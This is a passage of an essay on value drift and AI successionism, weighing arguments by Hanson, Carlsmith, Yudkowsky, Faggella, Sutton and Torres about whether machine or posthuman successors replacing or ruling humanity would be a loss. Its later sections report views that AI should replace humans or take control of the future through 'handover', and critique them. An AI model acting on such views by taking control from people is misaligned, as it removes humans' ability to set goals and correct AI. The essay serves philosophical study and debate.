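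Hanson, too, would find some futures disappointing. He told Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, that he would be disappointed by vast uniformity and hoped for many complex parts interacting in interesting ways. That standard alone would allow more futures than Yudkowsky's list does, since a network of unconscious machines could be complex. Carlsmith wonders whether a diverse ecosystem of office supplies would be much better than paperclips alone.

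Hanson expects artificial minds to have real experiences. Grace had told him that a world where nothing happened except a number growing in a ledger would lack whatever she cares about. He asked whether she would be horrified to learn that wanting status explained most of her behaviour. She thought the important difference was whether anyone was having an experience and enjoying it. Hanson suggested that manufacturers could supply such experiences cheaply if their customers cared about them, but Grace suspected that people might prefer servants who felt nothing. If she is right, the market can't be relied on to preserve consciousness.

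### What the ancients would say

People have already lost many of their ancestors' values, and few mind. Hanson gave Mowshowitz a list of changes that would trouble visitors from ancient times. People have stopped worshipping the old gods, honouring their family lines and deferring to their elders. They talk back to authority, indulge themselves, put romance before family and are more promiscuous. Many of the visitors would also dislike how people now command and destroy nature.

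Mowshowitz thought an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would get over the shock and find a lot to like. Some of this approval would be for long lives, good houses and better health, which Hanson wanted to leave out because they are gains in power and have little to do with values. Mowshowitz expected more mixed reactions to the values themselves, but thought most ancient people would endorse most of them on reflection, including the rejection of slavery.

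He also thought that much ancient religion was practical. People worshipped Apollo to get something in return, and would be content to stop if they learned that there was no longer any practical reason to worship him. Hanson answered that most people don't think of their attitudes to marriage, children, war and death as means to anything.

Reflection would probably lead people to give up some values but not others. Aristotle believed that some people were slaves by nature. Carlsmith describes a traditional hope that someone could convince Aristotle this is wrong by explaining why. If so, Aristotle would have made a mistake by his own standards if he had somehow prevented abolition. A worshipper of Apollo is also mistaken, since Apollo doesn't exist. But a son who values obeying his father in everything for its own sake may have no false belief to correct. He could fully understand modern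 families and still find them shameful. By his standards the change is a loss, even if his descendants are happier.

A change of mind is also weak evidence if something other than reflection caused it. In another conversation that Lantz paraphrases, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentioned a book by Rebecca Goldstein in which Plato visits the present and immediately accepts modern values. Aaronson found this implausible, but thought the modern world might seem ordinary to Plato after a decade in it.

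If Plato lived among us for ten years, he might come to accept the abolition of slavery simply because he got used to it. Hanson thinks values usually change this way, with people going along as the world changes and arguments playing little part. One test would be to send a modern woman to live among Athenian slaveholders for ten years. If she came to accept slavery, Plato's acceptance of abolition would tell us little about whether abolition was an improvement.

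Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the ancients would still be by us on reflection. But even if they would approve of us, we might not approve of posthumans. Hanson told Aaronson that many people expect minds to converge only if they start out similar, so Plato might come to agree with us because he was human. Mowshowitz seems to hold a view like this. He would be mostly content with a galaxy full of people who had the values of China in 2000 BC, but he attributes this to how biological humans work and doesn't expect change in general to turn out so well.

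Aaronson cared more about the pace. He thought people would accept a change of 1% per generation, even if it eventually led somewhere very different. By the arithmetic of Gandhi's pills, 100 such generations would leave about 37% of the original values. Those generations would span about 2,500 years, slightly more than the time since Plato. Going slowly gives each generation more chance to influence the next, which was part of Aaronson's reason for preferring it, but it does not reduce the total loss.

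### Whether any changed descendants would do

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, answered it on the same day. He paraphrases their argument roughly like this:

1. Knowing how evolution or training formed a mind tells you little about what it will want in new conditions. It would have been very hard to predict from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception.
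2. So nobody can predict what today's AIs will want once they are far more powerful.
3. To get most of the things they could want, they would kill us.
4. Joyful minds, and minds that embody value in any other way, are rare among possible minds, so the AIs would probably embody little value.

Hanson objects that this argument proves far too much, because selection and training also change humans, partly through culture. By the same reasoning, any descendants who changed would be joyless and would kill anyone weaker than themselves, so people ought to prevent all of them from existing.

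He considers two reasons to treat AI differently. One is that AI might change faster, but he doesn't see why clock time should matter more than how much the minds involved live through. The other is that humans might be less pliable, but he thinks culture makes them very pliable. He also doubts the premises, because joy may be common, training may reveal something about what a mind will want later, and people may have a long time to respond to what AIs do and reward good behaviour.

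Falk Lieder, commenting on a copy of Hanson's essay, argued that even the ice cream was predictable. Animals evolve rough detectors for things that help them, such as sugar, and a new product can set off the same detectors. Erich Grunewald replied that this would not have helped anyone predict peacocks' tails, poetry, chess or monasteries. It seems easier to predict that a mind's wants will drift from their original purpose than to predict what it will want instead.

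Hanson's own account of foragers and farmers contains a reasonable answer to him for biological humans. If forager attitudes survived ten thousand years of farming because DNA makes them feel natural, then DNA limits how far culture can change people's values. But uploads who edited their own minds could remove this limit. Anyone who fears machines because their values might drift without end has the same reason to fear such uploads.

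Carlsmith had already replied to an earlier version of Hanson's objection. He considers the possibility that human values, left alone, would drift until our descendants created a world that we would find worthless even if we fully understood it. He concludes that people who care about the future would then have a reason to steer human values as well. The danger of this drift wouldn't make other dangerous changes in values safe.

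Hanson likes to ask whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks did not try to make their descendants more Greek. Carlsmith thinks the better question is whether the Greeks would be glad. Hanson seems to believe our values would horrify the Greeks even on reflection. If so, their restraint was a mistake by their own standards, and people who followed their example could expect their own descendants to horrify them.

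Carlsmith adds that steering need not mean brainwashing anyone. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. Someone diverts it to another button, which creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. Nobody has tampered with Sally's mind, because Sally never existed. He grants that training today's AI systems is less innocent, since it does not look like creating a mind from scratch.

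Hanson also told Grace that descendants should choose their own values because lasting control over them is neither feasible nor fair. If people in 1960 had decided what all future computers could be like, they would have decided badly, because people learn about most things by making them. Control would also require some kind of world government. He fears that a civilisation afraid of change would stay in its own solar system and slowly decay, and he would rather have very strange descendants who filled a million galaxies. He compares them to grandchildren who ignore their grandfather's wishes about how to use an inheritance.

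Hanson told Mowshowitz that some loyalties make more evolutionary sense than others. Favouring your family helps to spread your genes or ideas, but favouring people on Earth over future colonists does not, since the colonists would be your descendants too. He says the same of loyalty to biological minds, because artificial minds could carry our ideas, and he thinks a creature loyal to its lineage will outcompete one loyal to its present form. Perhaps it will, but this argument assumes that success is a sign of worth. A father who loves music has no reason to stop loving it when he learns that families who don't care about music will have more descendants.

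This dispute is therefore partly about final values. Hanson mainly wants his lineage to continue and do interesting things, while Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz care more about what its members want.

Anyone who wants to steer how values change has to decide who will do it. If slightly wrong values would ruin everything, humans may be a danger to one another. Carlsmith has friends who would happily repeat the best possible experience for ever, or live in a machine that gave them only pleasant feelings. If they would still choose this on reflection, Yudkowsky's argument puts them in the same class as the paperclip maximiser. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest surplus of happiness over suffering, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who want the least suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians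 might empty it to prevent suffering.

Enough reflection might bring all humans to similar values, but Carlsmith points out that this is a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Without it, the fragility argument could lead someone to distrust everyone else's values, and even the values they themselves would have after reading a book. But Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would create a much better future than one full of paperclips. If he is right, a future shaped by somewhat different values can still be good, and a few kinds of AI might have values close enough to ours too.

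### Values that never change

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard worried about the opposite, that machines might run the world forever by outdated values. Successful steering could produce such a world. If a singleton had taken charge in Aristotle's Athens and given every colonist a lasting desire to obey its laws, it might have spread slavery across the galaxy, with no later generation wanting to abolish it.

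*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals, reliably achieve them, and change them later. By this definition, the galactic Athenians would have lost control even if the singleton did exactly what its founders asked.

Suppose a society has 100 values and would reject 20 of them on reflection. It could keep all 100 forever, let them drift and lose half at random, or reflect imperfectly and drop 15 of the 20 mistakes along with 8 of the 80 good values.

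| | Good values left | Mistakes left | Mistakes as a share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed for ever | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Random drift | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| Imperfect reflection | 72 | 5 | 6.5% |

Random drift removes mistakes, but it removes good values at the same rate. The counts, however, treat every value as equally important, and a single mistake, such as accepting slavery, might matter more than dozens of small losses. In that case, drift could be better than keeping every value fixed.

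Yudkowsky's metamorals are meant to allow this kind of reflection, and Carlsmith says that steering should leave room for moral progress. Hanson doubts that anyone could control values indefinitely, and thinks creatures whose values never changed would be impoverished. His objection is weaker against a society that fixed only its methods of reflection. But those methods could drift too, as Moravec expected the constitutions of self-modifying minds to do.

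### Judging lives that nobody has lived

Nobody has met a posthuman, so people have very little to reflect on. Roden, in his book *Posthuman Life*, turns this ignorance into an argument for making posthumans:

1. Present technology might eventually lead to posthumans, so people have an interest in knowing what posthuman lives would be like.
2. Nobody can evaluate those lives before they exist.
3. People could find out only by making posthumans or becoming posthuman themselves.
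4. So people have an interest in doing one or the other.

In this case, he therefore rejects the precautionary principle, the rule that people should avoid a possibly disastrous action until they have good evidence that it is safe.

Hanson's remark about computers in 1960 supports the third step. But the engineers of 1960 could switch off a bad computer and judge it by the standards they had when they built it. People might be unable to reverse the creation of a posthuman. Those who became posthuman might also approve of the result only because becoming posthuman had changed their values, as Agar worried.

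The second step is too strong. People can't judge a whole posthuman life in advance, but they can judge some of its features. They don't need to try endless agony, or Yudkowsky's endlessly repeated experience, to have good reasons for avoiding it. The conclusion also describes only one interest among many. A man may be curious about the bottom of a mine shaft but care far more about getting home. If people can't tell whether posthuman lives would be good, they should prefer small, reversible experiments, which is close to Blackford's advice to start with moderate enhancement.

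### The case for replacing humans

Some people, often called AI successionists, now argue that machines may take humanity's place because posthumans would keep whatever was valuable about humans. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium they held in New York in September 2025. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He asks whether humans shouldn't hand the flame to AI if AI could carry it much further and have forms of bliss and moral value that humans could never imagine.

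A researcher from a major AI company told Vox reporter Sigal Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived, because developers had trained the machines on human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, takes a similar view. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he says that humanity's light, including its understanding and perhaps its consciousness, "can go on without meat humans". According to an essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compares AIs to children and sees nothing sacred in human DNA.

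Their argument seems to need these steps:

1. What is valuable about humans is something like consciousness and understanding, which doesn't depend on human bodies or DNA.
2. AI successors would have all of it, and perhaps more.
3. It would be worth as much in them as it is in humans.
4. If everything valuable about a group survives in its successors, replacing the group involves no loss.
5. So replacing humans with these successors would involve no loss.

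Many opponents of succession would accept much of the first premise. Carlsmith notes that people like Yudkowsky don't mind that AI minds run on silicon.

The second premise is the weakest of the factual ones. The company researcher's remark about human text shows at most that the machines would have a record of human values and some understanding of them. Baines and colleagues' dispatcher could quote its charter and then break it. There is also no agreed test for consciousness, so humans might hand over to machines that talked beautifully about consciousness but felt nothing.

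The fourth premise is the weakest of the moral ones, because it treats people as containers for something valuable. Suppose a family murdered its neighbours, moved into their house and proved to be kinder and cleverer than the neighbours had been. Nobody would deny that something had been lost. The neighbours wanted to go on living and to see their own children grow up, and these wishes were about themselves and particular other people. Samuel writes in Vox that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This shows that someone would lose if successors replaced humans, though not that humans matter more, since the successors would presumably be valuable to themselves too.

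Even if all the premises were true, they would not give humans or machines a reason to replace humanity, because successors could have everything valuable about humans while humans were still around. Successors that kept human sympathy might also be unwilling to get rid of people. But sympathy has not stopped humans from driving many other species to extinction, so people might not want to rely on it.

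Faggella's position is more conditional than the image of the flame suggests. In a 2025 *Wired* article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he says the goal of advanced AI should be a mind so capable and wise that people would happily let it decide the future of life in their place. This sounds as if the people about to be replaced would have to endorse it, and if so, he would need to persuade far more of them. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the New York symposium that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella said that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

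Hanson's argument is about survival. In an interview that Faggella summarises in *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Hanson warns that humanity is losing the capacities that made earlier civilisations robust. He expects the present world order to collapse and a more adaptive one to replace it unless humanity radically changes course. The introduction to Ivan's interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, summarises Hanson's view as "humanity's superpower is cultural evolution, and we broke it". A more adaptive successor could be a human culture, and being adaptive would not make it good. Hanson's case for accepting artificial successors depends on his willingness to count them as descendants.

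In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, Faggella names a civilisation as the successor rather than a machine. A civilisation could become wiser with humans still in it.

People might also accept succession because the idea is comforting. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that the risks of AI are painful to think about, and that ideologies will spread if they relieve this pain by presenting human replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This could explain why successionism is popular, but it doesn't refute the argument for succession, because comforting ideas are sometimes true.

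### Machines, transformed humans and handover

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term "AI successionism" covers only one way of replacing humans. AI successionists want separate machines to take over. Many others in Silicon Valley dislike that idea but hope to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres, a critic of both groups, calls both pro-extinctionist and expects them to argue in public about which kind of replacement is best.

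The difference between an upload and a machine matters for values, at least at first. An upload starts with a human's values, while a machine starts with whatever values its makers manage to give it. Moravec's upload shows that both could end up equally far from the values humans started with. The difference also matters to anyone who wants to be uploaded, if a person can survive the process. It matters much less to someone who wants to stay as she is and finds that either kind of posthuman has left no room for her.

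Torres distinguishes the replacement view from a coexistence view, whose supporters want posthumans to exist alongside ordinary humans. Torres considers coexistence totally implausible, because humans would be useless to posthumans and would take up resources that posthumans could use for other purposes.

But the resources would be very small. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If posthumans could collect the rest, they could leave the whole planet to humans and give up less than a billionth of their energy. Even a slight fondness for humans might be enough reason to do so. Locusts would have no such fondness, and posthumans under severe competition might not be able to spare even that much energy, so Torres could still be right.

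Torres also classifies people by where their hopes would probably lead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres grants that Amodei would probably never say in public that the human species should die out. Someone can want posthumans to exist without wanting all the consequences a critic expects.

By the autumn of 2026 people were also arguing about handover, in which humans survive but give a superintelligence control of the future. On 5 October Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace humans.

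Scott Alexander defended a gentler version, according to Zhou (2026) in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, writing that if a superintelligence had godlike intelligence and benevolence, people should simply ask it to arrange the universe as it saw fit. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, found after three weeks in San Francisco that many people there saw rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. One of them, who was building such systems at a large AI company, did not prefer this outcome but saw no alternative.

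In late November, Amodei denied that he or Anthropic supported handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, replied that it was reasonable to infer their support from what Amodei and other Anthropic leaders had written and said. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover.

Under a perfectly benevolent ruler, humans might get everything they wanted except the power to decide. They would still have lost control by Chin and colleagues' definition, because they could no longer set the goals. How bad this would be depends on why they valued deciding. Someone who wanted a vote only as protection against bad rulers would lose nothing, but someone who wanted people to govern themselves even if a machine would govern better would lose a final value. A truly benevolent ruler would have to consider that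 loss before taking power.
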